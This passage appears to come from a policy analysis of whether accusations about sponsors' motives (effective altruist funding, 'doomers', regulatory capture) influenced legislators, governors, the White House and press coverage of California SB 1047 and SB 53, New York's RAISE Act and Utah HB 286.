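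The most sceptical member on record was Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair. He said that nobody but Wiener had described the bill to him as light-touch, and that he had not had time to hear from everyone it would affect. But he told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy." Patterson abstained that day and voted no in August. His remark suggests that if he came to believe cranks were behind the bill, he did so over the summer.

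Wiener defended himself against the charge of extremism, though nobody in the room had made it. He said that people in the AI field had pressed him to require government licences and impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it acted reasonably, and that he had refused both. He was probably answering critics outside the room. His account also presented him as a moderate between industry and the safety advocates, which would have been awkward to claim if the advocates had controlled his office.

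### SB 53 a year later

By the time the same Assembly committee heard SB 53 on 11 September 2025, the 2024 attacks had circulated for a year, long enough for any lasting suspicion of Wiener's backers to reach its members. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows no such suspicion. Ronak Daylami of the state Chamber of Commerce, who had called SB 1047 unworkable the year before, thanked Wiener for his work, kept a position of "opposed unless amended" and left the details to her letter. Three other trade associations followed her.

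Diane Dixon, by then the Republican vice chair, asked what the worst case was and whether it included something that could destroy the human race. Wiener talked about weapons, banks and the electric grid. Dixon agreed that these would be horrific and asked why criminals would obey the law, a common objection to any regulation.

A lobbyist for Anthropic spoke in support of the bill at this hearing. Five weeks later, Sacks accused the company of running a regulatory capture strategy. The lobbyist's appearance gave legislators a clear opportunity to raise that theory, but no member asked why a leading developer wanted the law, and no opponent suggested a reason. Dixon instead asked why the large platforms were not taking a position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them.

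### The August amendments

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, as it came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The amendments replaced criminal penalties with civil ones, dropped the new state agency and loosened the standard that developers had to meet. The June text required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final text required "reasonable care". Wiener also added a spending threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so that a startup adapting another company's large model would take on the original developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million.

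Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and in August it told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It still disliked the checks on cloud customers and the state's power to go to court before any harm had happened. Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress had also criticized the perjury clause. The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the change to that clause a week later but said most of its main concerns remained.

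Each amendment dealt with a penalty, a threshold, a legal standard or an agency, all of which opponents had criticized on substantive grounds. None was a response to an attack on motives. The changes Wiener accepted reduced the burden on every company, including startups, and a firm trying to shut out its rivals would not seek that. Someone who believed the capture theory could still have taken them as confirmation, because a leading AI developer had asked for changes and got many of them.

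Substantive objections can be traced from opponents' letters to changes in the bill's text. In June the Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could avoid the bill's duties only by showing that a model was safe before training it, which they could not do without training it. The privacy committee's staff quoted the complaint, agreed that the clause made little sense and removed the exemption. That made the bill stricter, because every covered developer now had to comply. Staff also quoted the Chamber's objection to the shutdown requirement and narrowed that duty to copies a developer controls. No similar evidence connects accusations about EA money or doomer beliefs to any line of the bill.

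### Effects on the backing groups

The clearest effect of an attack on motives was on its target, Dan Hendrycks. After the Pirate Wires coverage of July 2024, he gave up Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for security flaws. He probably would not have done so that month without the criticism. The attack was accurate and specific, and it removed a real conflict of interest.

The conflict-of-interest story about Gray Swan did not make legislators warier of outside audits, which would have been a business opportunity for a company like that. The bill originally provided only for optional accreditation of auditors. The Assembly privacy committee made audits compulsory from 2028 in its June amendments. If the story had persuaded members that the bill was a scheme to enrich its backers, the audit requirement would have been the obvious thing to cut. The final text kept the requirement and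 moved the start date up from 2028 to 2026.

A year later, in July 2025, the same committee added third-party audits to SB 53 and approved the bill 9–0 over the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The law that Newsom signed does not require audits. At the September hearing, Encode's witness attributed the last round of changes to negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders over the treatment of large developers, so compliance costs probably had more to do with the loss of the audit requirement than Hendrycks did.

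The second possible effect is that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund disappeared from the list of backers. In April 2024 its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, sat beside Wiener as one of two main witnesses for SB 1047. When the Assembly committee took up SB 53, Encode and Economic Security California Action testified and a representative of the Secure AI Project stated its support, but the Action Fund was absent. Neither Wiener nor the witnesses explained why.

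Wiener may have wanted a bill that opponents could not tie to Hendrycks. He would have had reason to be careful even if no colleague believed the charges, because answering questions about a backer takes time away from the bill. But the absence of the Center's group may have had other causes. Wiener drew on the report of Newsom's expert group when he expanded SB 53 in mid-2025, so he may have needed less outside help with drafting, and advocacy groups often change priorities between sessions. Even if the attacks drove the Center's group off the list, its former counsel, Calvin, stayed in the campaign. By October 2025 he was general counsel of Encode, one of the three groups that did back SB 53.

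The accusations continued after the backers changed, and Sacks aimed his at Anthropic. A sponsor who drops a controversial ally may lose the ally's expertise and still face the same accusation of hidden interests over a different backer.

### Conversations off the record

Legislators hear most arguments about a bill outside hearings. When Umberg began questioning Wiener in April, he said he was going over concerns they had already discussed, and Wiener agreed to most of his requests on the spot. Patterson described people poring over the June amendments outside his office the day before the hearing. Wiener said he had met with large and small technology companies, venture capital firms, academics and advocates. Any of them could have mentioned EA money to a legislator or an aide without the remark appearing in a transcript.

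Legislators also have reasons not to repeat such a remark in public. Accusing a colleague of fronting for a fringe movement insults him and invites a demand for proof, while arguing that a bill will hurt startups carries neither risk. So a member influenced by the doomer charge would probably have given a substantive reason instead. The absence of the charge from the hearings is much better evidence of what legislators were willing to say than of what they believed.

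Timing also weakens the evidence from 2024. Both SB 1047 hearings took place before Ball and Chau published their articles, so senators in April could not have repeated the charges in them. The SB 53 hearing and the August letters came later, which makes them more useful evidence. The floor debates at the end of August 2024 also came after the attacks, and members speak more freely when explaining a vote than when questioning a witness, so they were more likely to repeat the charges directly there than in committee. In Albany, the claim that Bores was serving the EA movement came after the RAISE Act debates had ended, but general talk of doomers had begun earlier and could have come up.

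Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted for SB 1047 in the privacy committee and against it on the floor, so her reasons would be the most worth knowing of any legislator's. In June she asked what harm there was in waiting, whether the proposed state agency could hire people with the right skills, and how long safety tests took. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told her the tests took weeks and cost at most a few percent of a $100 million training run. Wiener removed the agency from the bill in August, which resolved her concern about staffing, but she still voted no. The change did not answer her question about waiting, and by then OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, which would be reason enough for a cautious member to vote no. She may also have heard the claim that doomers were behind the bill, but nothing she said in June shows that she had it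 in mind.

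## The reasons governors gave for vetoing and signing

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the only point at which any of the three bills failed, so attacks on the sponsors could have made more difference there than in any floor vote. The veto also left better written evidence, because a California governor must return a vetoed bill with his objections, while legislators don't have to explain their votes. Hochul also gave written reasons when she signed the RAISE Act, after insisting on a rewrite.

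### The SB 1047 veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made three main objections, all substantive. He did not mention effective altruists, doomers, regulatory capture or any of the groups that backed the bill. He called the bill "well-intentioned", a courtesy that business lobbyists and House Democrats had also extended to Wiener.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce had raised the same worry with legislators in August. The criticism is fair, but it is an odd reason for a veto, because the threshold existed to spare startups and most opponents had complained all summer that it did too little to spare them.

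He also objected that the bill ignored where people use a system and whether it handles critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is the usual argument for regulating uses of AI instead of models. Supporters of the bill thought it missed the danger they were worried about, because a terrorist who adapts a model to design a pathogen will not obey rules about permitted uses, so the developer has to prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz made this case at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and a shorter version appeared in Astral Codex Ten. This disagreement did not depend on who had written the bill.

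Newsom's third objection was about evidence. He wanted rules to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what models can do and how quickly that is changing. He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was drafting and to risk studies by his own agencies. This objection is the closest he came to calling the sponsors doomers, since people who use that label also call the sponsors' fears unscientific. A suspicious reader could take his phrase "actual threats" as a polite way of calling those fears imaginary.

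The rest of the message makes that reading hard to defend. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The same day, he signed a bill requiring emergency officials to assess AI threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He would have had little reason to do this if he had come to see catastrophic risk as a concern only of cranks.

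### His remarks and his advisers

Newsom talked more about the economy in public than in his veto message. On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, he spoke at a Salesforce conference. He worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said of the industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quoted him: "I can't solve for everything."

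The law firm Covington & Burling noted that he was particularly concerned about the chilling effect on the open-source community. In mid-September he feared that the bill would hurt people outside the big companies, but in his veto message at the end of the month he complained that it left smaller models alone. Both worries could be sincere, but extending the bill to smaller models would have made the first much worse. The message probably did not give all his reasons, and his earlier remarks suggest that competitiveness mattered more to him than he wrote.

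Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also described standing backstage at the conference while two leaders in the field argued for and against signing. By his own account, then, private persuasion mattered, and any caller could have brought up doomer billionaires. But he said the decision depended on how persuasive the caller was, and the callers with the best access to him had stronger arguments, such as jobs, tax revenue and the opposition of Democrats in Congress.

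Newsom then named three academics to help the state write better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had opposed SB 1047 in print and ran an AI startup, World Labs. Its investors included a16z, which had led much of the campaign against the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the groups behind SB 1047, called it "ironic" to give the job to outspoken critics of the bill and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that if a startup founder had a conflict of interest, so did the big technology companies that had always had the largest say.

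This argument about motives came from the bill's own side, and it predicted the outcome poorly. The advisers' report became the basis for SB 53, which Olle's group backed. Astral Codex Ten had compared Newsom's new committee to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer, and the prediction this implied was also wrong.

### Rival explanations for the veto

Supporters of the bill mostly did not believe Newsom's veto message. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California thought he had vetoed SB 1047 because it was not comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz looked for someone who took the message at face value and found one, Dean Ball, who accepted at least some of it. Ball had also written one of the best-known attacks on the bill's sponsors.

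**Lobbying and donors.** Most of those who doubted Newsom's stated reasons thought that rich technology investors had killed the bill. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, blamed an industry pressure campaign in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same case in more detail. They mainly suspected Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom. According to Astral Codex Ten, Conway gave $200,000 to help defeat the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and apparently lobbied against the bill. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of the governor. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to the campaign against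 the recall.

Donations and access show that these people could reach Newsom, but not what they told him or whether he would otherwise have signed. His record on other bills is better evidence. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and he vetoed a second version the day before he announced the SB 1047 decision. Both bills had the backing of the Teamsters, a labour union that nobody could have called a front for effective altruism. Newsom still gave much the same kind of reason as he did for SB 1047, that California had to protect its workers without losing its lead in technology. But in 2024 he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of Chamber of Progress, an industry group.

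**Pelosi and other Democrats.** According to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico story, Lofgren wrote to Newsom and to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly, and personally urged lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote. Nancy Pelosi, a close ally of Newsom, came out against it in August and praised him less than an hour after the veto. The story adds that many people saw Pelosi's opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener. Wiener and Pelosi's daughter both wanted her seat in Congress. If they were right, hostility to the bill's author did affect its fate, but that hostility came from the contest for Pelosi's seat and had nothing to do with EA. The evidence for this motive is insiders' opinion. There is much stronger evidence that Pelosi's public opposition gave Newsom political cover, because he could veto a fellow Democrat's bill with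 the former House speaker on his side.

**Presidential ambition.** Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president within eight years. Mowshowitz and Transformer also listed ambition among the causes of the veto. The explanation is plausible, but nobody offered evidence beyond Newsom's incentive. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that September, so any presidential campaign of his own was some way off.

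**Sincere disagreement.** Jim Wunderman, whose business group, the Bay Area Council, includes large technology companies, thought Newsom simply believed that the bill would "put the brakes on" AI in California. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED in *California Blinks* that many people in Sacramento could not judge how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have looked safer when so many people were calling the bill dangerous. Kousser's explanation fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the call better than any theory that he had decided early. It also overlaps with the lobbying explanation, since many of those warnings came from lobbyists.

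Nobody in any of these camps credited the veto to the attacks on the sponsors, and neither did anyone who spoke for Newsom. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, told Politico that the governor rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry and thought the state could protect the public and encourage innovation at once. Dee Dee Myers, who ran his business development office, told the Los Angeles Times about "smart regulations" that balance different interests. Brian Chau, who had reason to claim a victory for the doomer attack, wrote about the bill's links to EA donors in From the New World after the veto. But when he summarised the opposition, he listed Pelosi, the House science committee's Democrats, a Republican congressman and open letters from academics and founders.

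Aides would be unlikely to tell a reporter that gossip about a senator's allies had swayed their boss, so their silence proves little by itself. The stronger evidence against a direct effect is that many other causes could each have been enough to produce the veto. Politico's reporters called it one of Newsom's least surprising decisions of the year and could explain it by his history, his donors and his friends in Congress.

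An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Newsom said that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and had divided a lot of people. If the size of the dispute made him cautious, then whatever enlarged it helped to cause the veto. The attacks on doomers and EA money enlarged it, but so did the false claim that developers would go to jail, the open letters from academics, a confrontation between Wiener and startup founders at Y Combinator, Elon Musk's endorsement, and a letter to Newsom from more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures. The dispute would still have been very large without the attacks on motives.

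### Signing SB 53

Newsom signed a second frontier-AI bill by the same author on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that the law built on the report he had commissioned, balanced innovation with public safety and filled a gap left by the federal government. He again did not mention the groups that had promoted the bill.

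Governor Newsom's 2024 veto message implied that he might sign a bill without the faults it listed, so SB 53 can be used to check the reasons he gave.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Was it still true of SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Covers only the largest models | Yes. A revenue test for its main duties narrows it further |
| Ignores where a system is used | Yes. Duties still depend on the model and its developer |
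| Lacks empirical analysis | Largely met. The bill followed the experts' report |
| Cannot keep pace with the technology | Partly met. A state department must recommend updates every year |
| May hold back innovation | Largely met. No shutdown duty, compulsory audits or ban on releasing dangerous models |

The two objections that had drawn the most ridicule, on size and use, applied to SB 53 at least as strongly as to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it anyway, so they cannot have been essential to him. The bills differed in the burden on developers and the source of the recommendations, and both differences fit his remarks about competitiveness and his demand for expert evidence. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* presented the law in roughly those terms. Newsom described it differently a few days before signing, when he appeared to endorse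 the bill without naming it. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

The governor's office was also more involved with SB 53. After the SB 1047 veto in 2024, Wiener told KQED that the office had not engaged with him as that bill went through the legislature. Wiener later thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Li, Chayes and Cuéllar endorsed the law in the same release. It would have been awkward for the governor to veto a bill that his advisers had shaped and his staff had negotiated.

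In 2025, Wiener was still the author, and Meta and OpenAI still lobbied against his bill, according to Government Technology. OpenAI wrote to Newsom to warn of duplicative rules. If suspicion of Wiener's circle had weighed heavily in 2024, it should have had some effect on the 2025 decision. The absence of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund may have made signing a little more comfortable, but the bill had also lost the provisions that industry most opposed, which is enough to explain the signature. Presidential ambition doesn't help choose between these explanations, because it could explain both a veto that pleased donors in 2024 and a signature that upstaged Washington in 2025.

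### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's governor can reshape a bill after the legislature has passed it. She sends the sponsors a marked-up text, or redline, and offers to sign the bill if the legislature agrees to make the changes soon afterwards through chapter amendments. The sponsors bargain from a weak position because the alternative is a veto.

Hochul's redline, sent on 9 December 2025, crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53, according to two people who had seen it. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Issie Lapowsky's report in Transformer, quotes one of them as saying that the message to legislators was "Take it or leave it." Legislators negotiated for ten days and won back several provisions.

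| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline | Agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue test |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |

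The revenue test matters because a company can build a very capable model before it earns much. The test would also exempt some foreign developers (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The redline dropped a clause on "knowledge distillation", in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The sponsors had written that clause with the Chinese firm DeepSeek in mind. In return for these changes, they got a new oversight office and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in detail.

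Industry had asked for most of the changes in Hochul's redline. AI companies and startups had urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and the trade association Tech:NYC had publicly asked for the same. Some of Lapowsky's sources thought the redline went further than Tech:NYC had sought, since the association preferred parts of the original bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had backed a push for an outright veto since the summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The American Innovators Network, one of the groups Andreessen Horowitz funded, spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year.

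Both sides also raised money for the governor. Conway and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, Dayen reported in *The American Prospect*, and Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that she had let the bill sit for months to collect donations from everyone. Her spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations did not affect government decisions.

Hochul gave two substantive reasons. She wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). This does not fit her redline very well, because she had proposed replacing a detailed safety protocol with a "framework" describing a developer's general approach. Legislators insisted on putting detail back. Her other reason explains the changes better. She said the law created "a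 unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government did nothing, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The companies had asked for a law that matched California's, and Tech:NYC thanked her for it on the day she signed.

The campaign against Bores is the only attack on a sponsor that could have reached a governor while she was deciding on a bill. Leading the Future named him as a target in November, and its first advertisement against him appeared in the same week as the redline. One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Lapowsky also thought the group might have been aiming at Hochul, because the advertisement appeared many months before the primary election.

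A gut reaction from an anonymous critic of the rewrite is weak evidence, and events before November weaken it further. In early October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders thought a veto unlikely but feared that Hochul would dilute the bill under industry pressure. It listed the spending threshold, the requirement for detail and the ban on releasing dangerous models as the provisions at risk. Hochul targeted all three in her redline. People who followed the bill had therefore foreseen the rewrite, based on ordinary lobbying, before anyone spent money against Bores.

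Hochul could have feared the super PAC without believing its claim that Bores was a tool of the EA movement. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, which would be alarming whatever it said, and the advertisement attacked the bill over jobs and innovation. Hochul also negotiated with Bores until the last week and claimed credit for his law, which suggests she was not trying to distance herself from him publicly.

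The legislature passed the agreed changes early in 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The State Senate voted 58–1, the same as in June, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. But the senators were voting to soften the law, so the result doesn't show whether the campaign had reduced support for Bores in Albany.

### The White House

At least one accuser held office in Washington. David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI when he made his accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Attacks on motives should have been most likely to influence official decisions there.

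On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which warned states that the federal government might sue over their AI laws. The order objects to the burden those laws place on business, as trade associations had been doing for two years. American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", it reads, and "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative" (quoted by the Utah radio station KUER, 2026). Sacks may well have wanted the order because of his suspicions about Anthropic, but its justification rests on the laws' effects and leaves aside who promoted them.

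If anything, the order gave Hochul a reason to sign a bill. She signed eight days later and posted on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

Federal pressure worked much better on a Republican legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February 2026, the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its entire argument is one sentence, in which officials said they were "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

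Officials also spoke to Fiefia several times and told him that no amendment would help, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The bill reached the House floor, where the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside. It never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026).

The administration's public reasons were unclear. Fiefia told NPR that nobody had explained what the memo meant, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Michael McKell, the bill's Utah Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security, but he did not elaborate when KUER asked. The law firm Mintz, in *White House Opposes Utah AI Transparency Bill Amid Broader Federal Preemption Push* (2026), noted that the December order had seemed to exempt state laws on child safety, the subject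 of much of HB 286. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, blamed Sacks personally, though the memo came from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs and does not name him.

Opponents could have made the usual charge of ties to effective altruism against the Utah bill. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt endorsed it, according to Utah News Dispatch, and Astral Codex Ten had described him in 2024 as a long-time effective altruist. The White House left this out of its memo. The charge would have been awkward to make against a bill whose Republican sponsor was telling colleagues about a teenager's suicide. It was also unnecessary, because a one-line objection from a Republican president's staff was enough to worry a Republican majority.

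Given the timing, the memo is the most likely cause of the bill's failure, although some members may have had their own doubts. Utah's legislators were still interested in regulating AI, since a separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing after HB 286 stalled.

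## Where the attacks spread: the press and the technology sector

In October 2023, a month after Wiener published his outline of SB 1047 and four months before he introduced the bill, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This was the general press's best chance to start asking who was behind AI bills. Other outlets picked up the story, but most shifted its focus to something else.

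### How other outlets retold Politico's story

Fortune's AI newsletter summarised the findings within days. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators leading AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a related area. Richard Blumenthal sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had just unveiled plans for AI licensing, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for the House Science Committee. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such staff.

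Lazzaro presented this as corporate lobbying. She described Open Philanthropy as having Silicon Valley backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentioned its fellows alongside the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. She never used the words "effective altruism". On the right, Miguel (2023) wrote in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* that rich companies were stoking fear of AI to get policy "favorable to their bottom line". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing".

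The corporate reading had some basis, because a former OpenAI employee was advising a senator on a committee that wanted licences, and licences can protect the firms that already hold them. But Miguel's version is wrong. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows didn't win much loyalty either. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote her letter against SB 1047 the following August.

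Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a report for the news site Semafor, focused on effective altruism. She wrote in her own voice that most of the new AI policy groups in Washington had links to the movement, and that lawmakers would need views from "outside this bubble". She also reported that the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. The funding had therefore been public for ten months when Ball focused his attack on it in August 2024. One of her subjects, Daniel Colson, had been an active leader in the movement but was trying to distance himself from it after Bankman-Fried's arrest. So the label was already a liability in Washington by 2023, because of a fraud case, not an AI bill.

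### Coverage of the three bills

The charge had little prominence when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A small sample of reports from that day and the next suggests how news desks introduced the fight to people who had not followed it: Brice (2024), *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, in Fortune; Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024); the Los Angeles Times report; Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024); and ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press story. Two newsletters written for people already in the argument offer a contrast.

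| Report | How it introduced the fight | Effective altruism, doomers or capture |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Brice) | A fierce debate within the tech community | None anywhere in the article |
| Los Angeles Times | Silicon Valley against; Musk and prominent AI researchers for | None in the headline or opening |
| Axios | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic and Musk cautiously for | None in the headline or opening |
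| Michigan Public | A bill that divided Silicon Valley but passed the legislature easily | None in the headline or opening |
| ABC News | A blow to efforts to rein in a fast-moving industry | None in the headline or opening |
| From the New World (opponent) | A bill written by a group with links to effective altruist donors | Effective altruism, in the writer's own voice |
| Astral Codex Ten (supporter) | The inside story from the bill's supporters | Capture, as a claim to rebut; "AI doomers", as a name for its own side |

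Checking only headlines and openings shows which claims were prominent, but it would miss a charge that a reporter quoted in the twentieth paragraph. A full count would cover every story on the three bills over two years, which is a far larger job. Still, reporters consistently sorted the two sides by company, and anyone who had heard that SB 1047 was a plot by the big AI firms would have learned from the Axios summary that three of them opposed it. Brice also wrote in her first sentence that the bill aimed to limit "the most existential threats" of AI, a plain description of an aim that opponents mocked as doomerism.

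From the New World named the donors Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn in the second of its opening points, ahead of Pelosi and the bill's other opponents. Politico, which had made these donors a national story a year earlier, gave more ordinary political reasons for the veto.

The New York Times touched on the movement's influence on Wiener in a friendlier way. A passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten traced his idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers and "amateur philosophers" talked about the future of AI. The blog's author added that somebody had once asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she later heard he had taken her words to heart. That is better evidence of the movement's influence on Wiener than anything Ball had printed, though the influence came through conversation and involved no money. It came out after the veto, so opponents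 had not needed it to defeat the bill.

Coverage of the two later laws focused on a different suspicion, that industry had got its way. KQED described SB 53 in a headline as "Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes", and City & State called the New York rules "watered down" in its headline on the RAISE Act. The capture charge did make headlines in October 2025, when Sacks made it against Anthropic, and editors attributed it to him. Andreessen had made a similar argument two years earlier, but Sacks made it from the White House and named a company, which is more obviously news.

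Reporters treated the effective altruism charge against Bores in the same way. Weigel's 2025 story for Semafor reported it as the opinion of the super PAC's spokesman, next to Bores's reply about a boogeyman. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) described the mood against the technology industry in the midterm campaigns, covering data centres, licence-plate cameras and children's phones, and found no techno-optimism in any of the campaigns. AI was by then a much bigger political story than in 2024, but he did not mention effective altruists, doomers or capture, or discuss the sponsors' motives.

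### Newsletters and podcasts for technology readers

The full version of the attack appeared mostly in outlets for people who already followed AI. Pirate Wires published Ball's article on Wiener's backers and the coverage of Hendrycks's startup, and Midha urged podcast listeners to oppose the bill. Ball left out effective altruism when he wrote for an Orange County newspaper, and this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of audiences on this subject.

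Some of what technology readers saw was ordinary reporting. From the New World quoted the independent journalist Tim Lee, who wrote that human extinction "seems to have been the principal concern" for Hendrycks, the head of an official sponsor. Lee stated this matter-of-factly, without Chau's talk of doomer billionaires. A reader of both men would have found it hard to separate the relevant information from the abuse.

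The most visible campaign may not have been the most influential. Astral Codex Ten called a16z's effort confrontational and dishonest and said it got most of the attention on Twitter, but thought that other opponents also mattered and may have had more influence with politicians. This assessment comes from a supporter of the bill who was angry at a16z and could easily have blamed the firm alone.

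Ball viewed the movement more warmly than his August article suggested. After the veto, in a passage Astral Codex Ten reproduced, he described AI safety advocates as "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and as long-term friends of technological progress. He worried that they would now join forces with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, and some supporters of SB 1047 were warning that the industry would get a harsher bill next time. Ball suggested that the advocates try smaller measures instead, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements. SB 53 contains two of the three. His praise and advice suggest that he had not meant to turn the people behind SB 1047 into outcasts.

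### What happened to the word "doomer"

Andreessen used "doomer" as an insult in June 2023, and Wiener was still objecting to it in August 2024. By that autumn, the people it described had begun using it themselves. Astral Codex Ten argued that SB 1047 showed "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech", and its author hoped this would answer socialists who had long suspected doomers of hyping AI on the industry's behalf. He was surprised by how fairly *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had covered the fight.

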